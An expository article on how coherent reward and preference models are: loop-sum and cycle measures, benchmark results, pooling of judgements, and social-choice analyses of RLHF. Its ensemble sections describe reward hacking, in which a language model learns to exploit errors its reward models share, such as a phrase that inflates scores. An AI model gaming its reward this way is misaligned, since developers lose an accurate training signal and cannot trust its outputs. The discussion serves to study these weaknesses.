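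They tested the method on currencies and films. The logarithms of exchange rates between seven currencies had no cyclic part beyond rounding error, so nobody could profit by exchanging money in a circle. For six films on Netflix, the cyclic share was 0.30 when they recorded only which film each viewer rated higher, but 0.77 when they used the difference in stars, so the same viewers' ratings looked much less coherent on the second scale. Two triangles containing *Witness* and *October Sky* had loop sums that were especially large relative to the difference between those two films' scores, which suggested that their order shouldn't be trusted.

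Noise also affects the cyclic share. Suppose a model has no real preferences and its log-odds are independent random errors of similar size. With n answers, the average cyclic share is then (n − 2)/n, which is 0.33 for three answers and 0.875 for sixteen. A high share may therefore mean strong cycles or only weak preferences, and we need the size of the remainder to tell which. A judge that returns only verdicts has infinite log-odds, so we must replace them with finite numbers such as 1 and −1, and the result depends partly on this choice.

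### Counting violations

The simplest measures count how often a model fails a check. One is the share of triples of answers that form a cycle. Kendall and Smith, whose count Jiang and colleagues build on, found that we can count the cycles without examining each triple. A triple without a cycle has exactly one answer that beats the other two, and an answer with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples. The number of cycles is therefore the number of triples minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all answers.

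The share of triples that form cycles needs a baseline. Sixteen answers have 560 triples, and a judge that chooses at random between the answers in each pair produces cycles in 25% of them on average. A share of 20% is therefore not far from random, and the highest possible share is 30%.

Sampling can create violations even if the probabilities are coherent. With Bradley–Terry probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, drawing one verdict for each pair produces a cycle 13% of the time. Sampling can also make verdicts seem to depend on the order of the options. If a model prefers a to b with probability 0.6 in either order, two sampled verdicts disagree 48% of the time. To measure the effect of order, we should compare how often the verdict changes when we swap the options with how often it changes when we repeat the question in the same order, or read the probabilities directly. Huntsman and colleagues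 asked for each consistency rating 100 times. They suggest changing the prompt or using a stronger model if the ratings vary widely or form two clusters.

The violation rate can vary widely depending on how we count ties. Suppose we show a judge 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks the same answer both times for 60 pairs, switches to the other answer for 10, and declares a tie in just one of the two orders for 30. The violation rate is 10% if we count only full reversals, 14% if we drop the pairs with ties, and 40% if we count every change.

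A rate also ignores how large each violation is, so a change from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as one from 0.99 to 0.01. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, instead measured how far a language model's degrees of belief violate such rules. They trained models on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations that work like "before" and "after". Its rules require, for example, that if x comes before y, then y comes after x and not before it.

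The measures can disagree even for three answers. In this table, a verdict is whichever answer has a probability above 0.5.

| a over b, b over c, c over a | Guaranteed loss | Cyclic share | Cycle in the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.12 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.27 | 0 | 0.11 | No |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | No |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.11 | 1 | Yes |

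Guaranteed loss and cyclic share rank the third and fourth rows in opposite orders. No group of people with rankings could produce the third row, but its verdicts contain no cycle. The fourth row describes the three raters correctly, yet its cyclic share is as high as possible. Guaranteed loss is the better guide for developers who want to model what a varied group prefers. Cyclic share shows how much of the preferences would be lost if developers replaced them with one reward score.

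### Distance between two reward functions

Measures of how much two reward functions differ are easy to mistake for measures of incoherence. The best known is EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare reward functions without training a system on each. It first removes differences that can't affect which behaviour is best, and then calculates a distance from the correlation ρ between the rewards:

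EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

For single answers to one prompt, this amounts to correlating the two sets of scores. If one model scores three answers 2, 1 and 0 and another scores them 1, 2 and 0, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. The two earlier models, one rewarding length and the other brevity, are both coherent, but they would be at the largest possible distance, 1, if one's scores were the negative of the other's.

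An EPIC distance of zero between two models doesn't make their answers interchangeable. EPIC ignores the scale of the scores, so a model that scores a, b and c as 2, 1 and 0 is at distance zero from one that scores them as 20, 10 and 0. Suppose we ask the first model to compare a with b, and the second to compare b with c and a with c. The log-odds are 1, 10 and 20, so the loop sum is 1 + 10 − 20 = −9. No single score function could have produced this mixture of answers, even though the two models rank a, b and c in the same order.

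### What a list of checks can miss

A preference model can pass a coherence check on every set of three answers and still be incoherent. Suppose a model compares six answers, a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 and b3. It assigns probability 1 to b1 beating a2 and a3, b2 beating a1 and a3, and b3 beating a1 and a2. It assigns 0.5 to every other pair. Each of the twenty triples fits some distribution over rankings, but no single distribution fits all six answers.

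The model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of three upsets: a1 beats b1, a2 beats b2, and a3 beats b3. No two of these can happen in the same ranking. If a1 beats b1 and a2 beats b2, then a1 beats b1, which beats a2, which beats b2, which beats a1. The probabilities of the three upsets can therefore add up to at most 1, but they total 1.5. A bettor who buys one ticket on each upset and one on each of the six certain wins pays 7.50 and gets back at most 7.

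When every pair has a finite log-odds, checking every triple is enough to show that a score function exists, but not that a distribution over rankings exists. Longer lists help, but the loop of 101 statements showed that no fixed group size is enough for every set of claims.

Developers usually check only a sample, which can't rule out rare violations. If 1% of triples are cyclic, a random sample of 300 triples will contain no cycle about 5% of the time. At that 1% rate, a set of sixteen answers would contain five or six cyclic triples on average.

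## How coherent are trained reward and preference models in tests?

In 2023, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, the University of Pennsylvania and Tencent tested whether reward models detect a small but important change in a question. Their paper, *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, introduced Contrast Instructions, a benchmark of paired instructions that look alike but need different answers. One pair asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, where the answer is cyan, magenta and yellow, and in additive models, where it is red, green and blue.

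The pairs come from four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing, and are used in two tests. The response test gives a reward model one instruction and checks whether the matching answer scores higher than the other. The instruction test keeps the answer fixed and checks whether it scores higher with its own instruction than with the similar one.

| | Response test | Instruction test |
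|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Standard reward models (7 billion parameters) | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| With both proposed remedies | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuned on contrast pairs | 64.2% | 62.9% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The human figures come from majority votes by three of the paper's authors on 100 examples. The standard reward models did much better on ordinary test data, with 75.6% accuracy.

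These poor results don't show that the models were incoherent. A model that ignored the instruction and scored only the answer would be perfectly coherent but would get about 50% on the response test. The instruction test compares scores from two prompts, and standard training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary for each prompt, so it doesn't train a reward model to pass this test.

The first of the paper's two remedies, ConvexDA, makes five versions of each training example by swapping words for synonyms, then trains on the one that differs most from the rest. The second, RewardFusion, averages an answer's score with the scores of very similar training answers, giving closer matches more weight. Together they added about four percentage points on each test.

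The researchers also trained two chatbots without either remedy, one with a standard reward model and the other with a reward model fine-tuned on contrast pairs. GPT-4 rated the second chatbot higher, at 3.89 out of 10 against 3.44 on single questions and 3.18 against 2.39 on longer conversations. Human raters found its answers more useful (57.8% against 50.9%) but hardly more factual (50.0% against 49.1%). The contrast pairs came with correct answers, so the improvement may be due to a more accurate reward model rather than a more coherent one.

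### Changes in wording

By 2025, reward models were scoring higher on standard benchmarks, but Wu and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to overfitting. Their benchmark, reWordBench, alters inputs in 28 ways, according to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). Some of these changes imitate the noise in everyday text, and others target code, mathematics or safety prompts.

Leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy after minor changes, sometimes falling well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Random errors alone would not push accuracy that low, so in those cases the changes made the models systematically score the worse answer higher.

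The 2023 models reacted too little to a real difference in meaning, while those in reWordBench were too sensitive to differences that shouldn't matter. The two benchmarks use different models and data, so they don't show whether reward models improved in between. Three months after reWordBench, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* used it to compare three training methods on both reward models and preference models. The 2026 study of robot recordings found that newer general-purpose models also change their scores when only the wording changes.

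All these tests concern one model that scores several related texts. None of them mixes the scores of separately trained models.

### Prices that don't add up

Rewording tests mostly check whether a model keeps two answers in the same order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sizes of a model's preferences also fit together. They gave language models a short description of what a person wants and asked two kinds of question. An item question asks for the most this person would pay for something, such as a flight. A pair question shows two flights with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change for the person to have no preference between them.

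Suppose that, according to the model, the person would pay $400 for flight x, on sale for $300, and $500 for flight y, on sale for $350. The person would gain $100 from the first offer and $150 from the second, so the second is better by $50. The model's answer to the pair question should therefore be that y could cost $50 more, and the test called P2 checks whether it is. If the answer is $20, the discrepancy is $30, or about 9% of the average price.

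The other test, P1, uses only pair questions. It compares the model's direct answer for offers a and b with the total of its answers along a path between them, such as a to m and then m to b. The difference is a loop sum, measured in dollars.

Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each and always in a fresh prompt. They compared the averages so that random variation between calls wouldn't count as incoherence. The table shows how often the discrepancy was too large to be plausibly due to chance. The last column counts the P2 comparisons in which the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

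| Model | P1 failures (of 96) | P2 failures (of 48) | P2 reversals (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 (69%) | 41 (85%) | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 (53%) | 37 (77%) | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 (39%) | 40 (83%) | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 (40%) | 31 (65%) | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (55%) | 42 (88%) | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 (6%) | 20 (42%) | 1 |

Even a coherent model would fail about 5% of comparisons by chance, so Qwen's result on P1 is unremarkable. Every model failed P2 far more often than that.

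Ford and colleagues also divided the questions into nine groups, three each for flights, apartments and hotels, each with a different description of the person. For every group, they looked for the item values that came closest to explaining all of a model's answers. Five models failed this test in all nine groups, and Qwen failed in four. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, so the larger errors may not mean that hotels are harder to judge.

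Qwen failed least often, but its answers didn't fit together better. Its remaining error was the largest of the six for both flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more from call to call, which makes a real discrepancy harder to detect.

In a smaller experiment, Ford and colleagues split four simple changes into more and more steps. For every model, the average P1 discrepancy was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with two. This suggests that we shouldn't estimate a large difference between two answers by adding up many small ones, though four cases are too few to establish a general law.

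P2 matters most for combining models because it compares answers to item questions, which resemble queries to a reward model, with answers to pair questions, which resemble queries to a preference model. If one language model gives conflicting answers to the two kinds of question, a reward model and a separate preference model could easily conflict too. But the audit covers only single models that answer separate questions, and Ford and colleagues say they didn't audit the scoring of chatbot answers.

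The audit also assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, which can be wrong for someone on a tight budget. A model that accounts for the budget when it names a maximum price might fail P2 without contradicting itself. People's stated prices also depend on how the question is worded, so we would need human answers to know whether the models do worse.

### Do a model's values fit one utility function?

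The most optimistic evidence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave language models many choices between two outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another, and sampled each choice independently. They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a score with some random variation. These functions fitted the choices well, and the fit was better for larger models. They concluded that the models had coherent preferences and that this coherence emerges with scale.

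In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reached a more negative conclusion using outcomes from the same list. They made stronger and weaker versions of each outcome and kept 100 "ladders" of seven tiers. A ladder about religious freedom could run from a right to pray at home up to a right to worship anywhere in public. They compared every tier with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each, switching the order of the pair for half of the comparisons. If a model prefers tier 5 to tier 4, it should choose tier 5 over a given statement at least as often as it chooses tier 4 over that statement. A model passes for one ladder and one statement if the tiers' win rate against that statement never falls at any step from tier 1 to tier 7.

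Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these curves passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on did best, at 80.1%. When a model compared two tiers of one ladder directly, it chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average, so confusion about the order of the tiers can't explain most of the failures. In the clearest cases, the model's choices form a cycle, where it chooses tier 5 over tier 4, tier 4 over the statement, and the statement over tier 5.

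Both findings can be right, because the studies count errors differently. A fitted utility function is scored on each choice it predicts, so a few contradictions hardly affect the overall fit. A ladder fails if the win rate drops at any step, even slightly. If each of the six steps had a 92% chance of not falling, independently of the others, only about 61% of the curves would pass. On a less strict measure, Ajayi and colleagues also found a lot of structure. The closest curve that moves in only one direction explained 93% of the variation in win rates.

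Mazeika and colleagues test whether choices among a fixed list of outcomes fit one set of scores, while Ajayi and colleagues test whether the same preferences hold when the outcomes change slightly. The second test is closer to how reward models are used, because they have to score answers that nobody has compared before.

The ladder test also has weaknesses. A flat curve passes, which is fair to a model that rejects all seven tiers in favour of the statement, but a model can also pass because the tiers have no effect on its choices. The two versions of Opus 4.6 had the lowest shares of curves with a statistically significant trend (58.0% with reasoning and 63.5% without), so some of their high score may come from flat curves. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which could have given it an advantage. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a base model, which had not been trained as an assistant.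 Ajayi and colleagues scored it from its exact probabilities, which rarely tie, so even a tiny drop would count as a failure.

On the effect of scale the two studies conflict more directly. In the ladder test, the medium-sized version of GPT-5.4 did better than both the smaller and the larger one:

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
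| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Three model sizes from one family are weak evidence about scale in general, especially because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. Reasoning raised the scores of all three but lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The pass rate also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of the curves about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreement in their training data. This would resemble the three raters whose majority preferences form a cycle, except that a single model would have learned the views of many people.

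### Asking the same question again

A model may also give conflicting answers because it has no preference or because the question is unclear. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about forced choices like those of Mazeika and colleagues. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison when one was available. A model that must choose without a preference may follow a weak cue, such as a familiar country name. Such choices could fit a utility function quite well without reflecting anything the model would otherwise favour. Indifference is less likely to explain the ladder results, since Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

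Graham and colleagues tried to rule out both explanations. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that have either high stakes or an obvious good answer. In one, a user who has had four beers asks for confirmation that it is fine to drive home. They sampled 20 free-form answers to each question from every model, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all 20 answers are compatible and 0.20 when one answer is incompatible with the other 19.

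The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of only 0.06, about what they would score if they gave one stray answer on three questions out of ten. Models that had narrow fine-tuning (further training on a single kind of example) did worse. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned to behave badly, for example on insecure code. The insecure-code version had an average entropy of 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities.

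Some of this incoherence may reflect general damage to the model. The insecure-code version lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test, and a version trained to exploit scoring rules lost 20. But most of the other versions lost almost nothing and still contradicted themselves more than the standard models did. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored normal coherence in the two versions where Graham and colleagues tried it.

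This study doesn't show whether reward models lose coherence in the same way, although developers also make them by fine-tuning language models on a narrow task. The study's fine-tuned models learned to misbehave, not to judge, and a reward model that returns the same score for the same text would pass a repetition test automatically. The result is more relevant to language models that write out their verdicts, because those verdicts can change from one sample to the next.

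### Categories and their parts

When a model judges statements, its probability for a broad category should equal the sum of its probabilities for the narrower categories within it. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial service, and Laya, a model with about 421 million parameters. Both classify text and return a probability for every option, but neither is a reward model.

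For each of 2,500 texts, Joy asked for the broad category, the specific label, and the specific label assuming each broad category in turn was correct. This allows two checks. The probabilities of the specific labels in a category should add up to the category's probability, and multiplying the category's probability by a label's probability given that category should produce the same probability as asking for the label directly.

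Both systems failed the first check by a wide margin. Joy measured the gap as the share of probability that would have to move between categories for the two answers to agree. Average gaps on the three datasets ranged from 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev and from 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya.

In one failure, a user asks for help paying an electricity bill. When asked for the label directly, Jev gives the correct one, "pay bill", a probability of 1. The dataset files this label under banking, but when Jev has to choose a broad category, it favours "utility" and gives banking a probability of 0, so the rebuilt probability of "pay bill" is also 0. Both answers fit the request, but the everyday meaning of "utility" conflicts with the dataset's categories.

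Part of Laya's incoherence comes from its design. It divides its internal scores by a number that depends on how many options there are: about 1.9 for two options, 1 for six to ten, and 0.5 for eleven or more. Halving the divisor doubles all the log-odds. On a dataset with 10 categories and 150 labels, questions about categories and questions about labels therefore use different scales, so the probabilities would probably be inconsistent even if the underlying scores agreed. Shuffling the options also changed Laya's choice of specific label in 62% to 77% of comparisons, compared with 6% to 20% for Jev.

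The disagreement also affected accuracy. On the dataset with 150 labels, Jev's accuracy was 91.0% when it chose among all the labels directly, but 68.1% when Joy rebuilt the probabilities from the categories. The same change raised Laya's accuracy from 23.1% to 44.4%. Jev was worse at choosing a broad category than at choosing a label directly, while Laya did very poorly when choosing among all 150 labels at once.

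### Writing an answer and checking it

A language model can also write an answer and then reject it in a separate query. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap by comparing the log-probability that the model would write each candidate answer with the model's log-odds of saying "yes" when asked whether that answer is correct.

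We shouldn't expect these numbers to match exactly. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" may both be correct, but most writers use the first far more often. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also prompt the model for an incorrect answer and subtract the log-probability it gives the candidate under that prompt. Suppose the model writes "helium" with probability 0.3 when asked for a noble gas and 0.003 when asked for a wrong answer, and "oganesson" with probabilities 0.001 and 0.00001. "Helium" is 300 times as likely as "oganesson" when the model is asked for a noble gas, but they get the same corrected score because each is 100 times as likely under the first prompt as under the second.

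They derive this correction from a model of a rational agent that is unsure which answers are correct and gives each possible set of correct answers a probability. For such an agent, the odds of accepting an answer equal the ratio of the two writing probabilities, multiplied by a factor r:

odds of "yes" = P(answer when asked for a correct one) / P(answer when asked for an incorrect one) × r

The factor r compares how readily the agent picks this wording when it believes the answer is wrong with how readily it does when it believes the answer is right. Rodriguez and colleagues assume r is close to 1 but can't measure it. They also tried a simpler correction, which subtracts the answer's log-probability when no question is given.

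| Task | Correlation, no correction | Correlation, best correction |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Writing code | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Naming members of a category | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The results are for Gemma 4 31B on code and Gemma 2 9B on the other two tasks. Much of the apparent inconsistency on two of the three tasks was due to how common the wording was. The simpler correction lowered the correlation for code to 0.22, so the choice of correction matters. Even with the best correction, the two roles often disagreed. Training each model to rank answers the same way in both roles raised the correlations to 0.63, 0.76 and 0.74 without making the models worse at checking.

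Other models wrote many of the candidate answers, so these correlations measure how a model scores a fixed list, not how often it rejects an answer it has just written. They are still relevant to a kind of separateness that matters in practice, because developers often use one language model both to write answers and to judge them.

### Separately trained reward models

None of these studies divided the linked parts of one question among independently trained reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models separately, but each model scored all sixteen candidate answers. Their results show how often the models disagree, but not how inconsistent a set of scores drawn from different models would be.

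A direct test would need only three reward models and a set of prompts, each with three answers, A, B and C. One model would compare A with B, another B with C, and the third A with C. The loop sum is always zero when a single reward model makes all three comparisons, so a nonzero sum would come from using different models. With preference models, researchers would first have to measure each model's own loop sums, since these may not be zero.

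To estimate what such a test might find, suppose each model's score for an answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of the three comparisons involves two such errors, so the loop sum contains six, and its standard deviation is 0.5 × √6, or about 1.2. That is larger than the log-odds of a 73% preference, which is about 1. The real figure could be higher if the models use different scales, or lower if they learned from the same data and make similar mistakes. An error that all three models share equally would cancel out of the loop sum, even if it made them all prefer the wrong answer.

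## What happens when the judgements of several models are combined?

Instead of dividing the comparisons among several reward models, developers usually have every model judge every answer and then combine the results. Each model's own scores are coherent, but the combination may not be. Suppose three reward models score answers A, B and C to the same prompt:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
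| Second model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third model | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding the scores gives a three-way tie. A majority vote gives the same cycle as the three raters' rankings: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A language model trained to follow the vote could switch from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B, since each switch wins a majority.

We can also turn each model's scores into Bradley–Terry probabilities and average those. For A over B the three probabilities are 0.73, 0.12 and 0.73, which average 0.527. The averages for B over C and C over A are the same, so this rule also produces a cycle, though a much weaker one, with a loop sum of 0.33.

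The total can't cycle because it gives each answer a single score. Majority voting and averaging probabilities treat each pair separately. Majority voting ignores how strong the preferences are, and averaging probabilities shrinks large differences, so the second model's lead of 2 for B over A counts for less than two leads of 1 in the other direction. But adding scores makes sense only if a point from one model is worth as much as a point from another.

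### What comparisons leave undetermined

Training on comparisons doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so each prompt's scores can be shifted by a different amount. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 1. Developers could choose a zero point by convention, such as the average score of ten sample answers to each prompt. A score would then show how an answer compares with the samples, so a good answer would score low if the samples were also good.

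These offsets don't matter when we add scores for one prompt, since they raise every total equally, but they do matter for other common rules. *DMoERM* compares its own method with three ways of combining reward models: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for the variance between models. For the first two models in the table, the lowest scores for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, so B wins. Adding 5 to all of the second model's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the lowest scores become 2, 1 and 0, so A wins. The winner also changes from B to A if we use the mean minus the variance.

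Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). Suppose a rule computes an answer's combined score from its individual scores alone. Under weak conditions, the arbitrary offsets can change how the rule ranks answers unless the rule is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. They had groups of people in mind, but the argument applies equally to models.

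A difference of 1 between two scores always means a preference of 73%, so the scale of the scores isn't arbitrary in the same way. But the size of the differences a model learns depends on how noisy its labels are. Suppose careful raters pick the more helpful of two answers 88% of the time, while hurried raters pick the less harmful one only 62% of the time. Models trained on these labels would learn differences of about 2 and 0.5. If the scores were added, helpfulness would count four times as much as harmlessness only because its labels were less noisy.

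Giving less weight to noisy labels is reasonable if both models measure the same thing, but hard to justify otherwise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put models on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by a measure of spread, both estimated on separate data. They note that this doesn't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. The scaling also makes a model that has learned almost nothing count as much as an accurate one.

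Another option is to learn the weights. *DMoERM* trains a separate expert for each attribute, such as empathy or richness of content, and then a small network that combines the experts' internal outputs to predict people's overall preferences. On role-playing conversations, accuracy on test pairs rose from 56% to 68% after the experts were added.

### Voting on statements

Majority votes can also conflict when models judge whether statements are true. Here each model is consistent:

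| | Accurate? | Helpful? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second model | Yes | No | No |
| Third model | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, cite the condition that for it to arise, the judgements must include a set of at least three that can't all be true, but could be if we dropped any one of them. Two majorities always share a voter, and that voter is consistent, so two majority verdicts can't contradict each other. Three majorities may have no voter in common, so their verdicts can be inconsistent when taken together. The cycle over A, B and C is an example, with "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" as the three judgements.

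A single model can pick up this kind of conflict from its training data. Betz and Richardson trained language models on texts by simulated authors, each of whom had consistent beliefs about the order of some items. The models' confidence in a statement roughly followed the share of authors who believed it. The models' contradictions were about as frequent and severe as those in the authors' combined votes. The texts were in a very simple artificial language, and Betz and Richardson leave open how much of the inconsistency in ordinary language models has this cause.

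### Averaging probabilities

The conflict disappears if we average probabilities instead of counting votes. If we treat each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, the averages are 2/3 for accurate, 2/3 for helpful and 1/3 for both, which fit a joint distribution. This is true in general, because the average of joint tables is another joint table. Statisticians call this method linear pooling. It also preserves marginal distributions, so we get the same result whether we average the tables and then add up a row, or add up the row in each table and then average.

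Linear pooling, which averages the models' probabilities, can give different results depending on whether the models are updated on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose one model gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being accurate and another gives it 0.2. The answer then passes a check that accurate answers are four times as likely to pass as inaccurate ones, according to both models. Updating each model first gives 0.94 and 0.5, which average to 0.72. Averaging first gives 0.5, which then updates to 0.80.

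Logarithmic pooling avoids this problem. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a yes/no question this amounts to averaging the log-odds, and in the example it gives 0.80 in either order. But it doesn't preserve marginals:

| | Husky | Malamute | Cat | Any dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
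| Second model | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Linear pooling | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Two models are each 90% sure that a photo shows a dog, but pooling their probabilities for three animals lowers this to 85%. Logarithmic pooling would have given 90% if we had asked only "dog or cat?" Under mild conditions, any rule that preserves both operations must copy a single model.

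This explains the results for the three reward models. If we exponentiate each model's scores and rescale them into a distribution over answers, the Bradley–Terry preference for A over B is the probability of A given that the choice is between A and B. Narrowing the choice to two answers is a form of updating. Averaging scores is logarithmic pooling, which gives the same result whether we update before or after pooling, so the combined preferences still fit one score function. Averaging the probabilities is linear pooling, which lacks this property. The resulting cycle of 0.527 still fits a probability distribution over rankings, because we would get the same probabilities by picking one of the three models at random and using it to choose.

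### What an ensemble can't average away

Developers combine reward models mostly to guard against errors. A language model trained to earn high ratings tends to find answers that its reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. Early studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found that using a group of reward models, called an ensemble, often reduces reward hacking. The members differed in details such as random seed, the order of the training data or the learning rate. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, ensembles worked better when the members' seeds differed during the initial training on general text as well as in later training. But all the members shared some errors, which the language model could still exploit.

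Afrin and Shihab calculate how much such shared errors limit an ensemble. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of J models has an error with variance:

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), five models reduce the variance to a fifth of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.6, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. At that level of correlation, a thousand models would be equivalent to no more than 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another model's judgement, and they prove that random noise in that judgement is indistinguishable from an error that all the models share.

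Models can share errors when they rely on the same representation of an answer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses ten scoring layers, each of which applies its own weights to the same 2,048 numbers from one frozen language model. If the language model produces the same numbers for a true answer and a false one, each layer gives both answers the same score.

Disagreement between the combined models is a poor warning sign of errors they all share. If every model scores long answers one point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks whether an answer to a mathematical problem is correct.

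### How optimisation finds the errors

Selecting the answer with the highest combined score favours good answers, but also answers whose quality the score greatly overestimates. Suppose a language model writes K answers and we keep the one with the highest average score. If the error of the average follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, then by Afrin and Shihab's bound, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most s√(2 ln K) on average, ignoring offsets. For s = 0.5, the limit is about 1.2 points with 16 answers and 1.9 with 1,000. An ensemble reduces s, but choosing among more answers cancels part of the benefit.

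Training a language model against the combined score can do more damage, because it changes which answers the model writes. If a strange phrase raises one of five models' scores by 10 points, the mean goes up by 2, which may be enough to beat a better answer. The language model then learns to use the phrase. Taking the lowest score would prevent this, but the result would depend on arbitrary offsets. If the phrase raises all five scores by 10, the mean and the minimum both rise by 10, and the variance penalty doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab's bound covers an adaptive search only if errors stay equally well behaved at each step, and they say this condition can fail during training.

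They also tested five reward models and judges on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, of which only about 3% were correct. On 120 test problems, the answer with the highest average score was correct 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Compared with the average individual judge, the full ensemble was correct 2.8 percentage points more often and overrated its chosen answers less. None of the other combination rules, including the lowest score and the variance penalty, was clearly better than a plain average at picking correct answers. These results are weak evidence about larger systems, because the language model was very weak and the test covered a single task.

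### Fitting one reward to many people

A difference between models may reflect a real difference between people, though everything above treats it as error. Developers usually combine people's judgements by training one reward model on everybody's choices, rather than by combining separate models. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes which voting rule this amounts to. With unlimited data and a model that can assign any reward to each answer, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative from the pool. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, and the predicted rate rises with the reward.

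The Borda ranking can differ from what the majority wants. Suppose three of five people rank three answers A-B-C and the other two rank them B-C-A. A beats each of the other answers by three votes to two. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons, while A wins 60% and C wins 20%, and the fitted reward ranks B first.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why the method works well in practice despite such failures. They prove that if exactly one person judges each pair of answers, any answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest fitted reward. If several people judge each pair, developers can get the same guarantee by replacing the votes with the majority's choice before training. In the example, A would then win both its comparisons and come first. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already convert votes this way.

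The guarantee for single labels applies only to the winner among the labels, who may not be the winner among people. If we pick one of the five people at random for each pair, A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.36, B wins both of its own with probability 0.40, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24, so B is still the most likely winner. Training on many similar prompts might not help, since a network that averages over them would learn the 60% and 100% preferences and move back towards the Borda ranking.

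The Borda ranking also depends on which answers are in the pool. If the pool contains four paraphrases of B, and people are evenly split between any two of them, each version of B wins 58% of its comparisons. A still wins 60% and now comes first, even though people's preferences haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which can express one answer in many ways.

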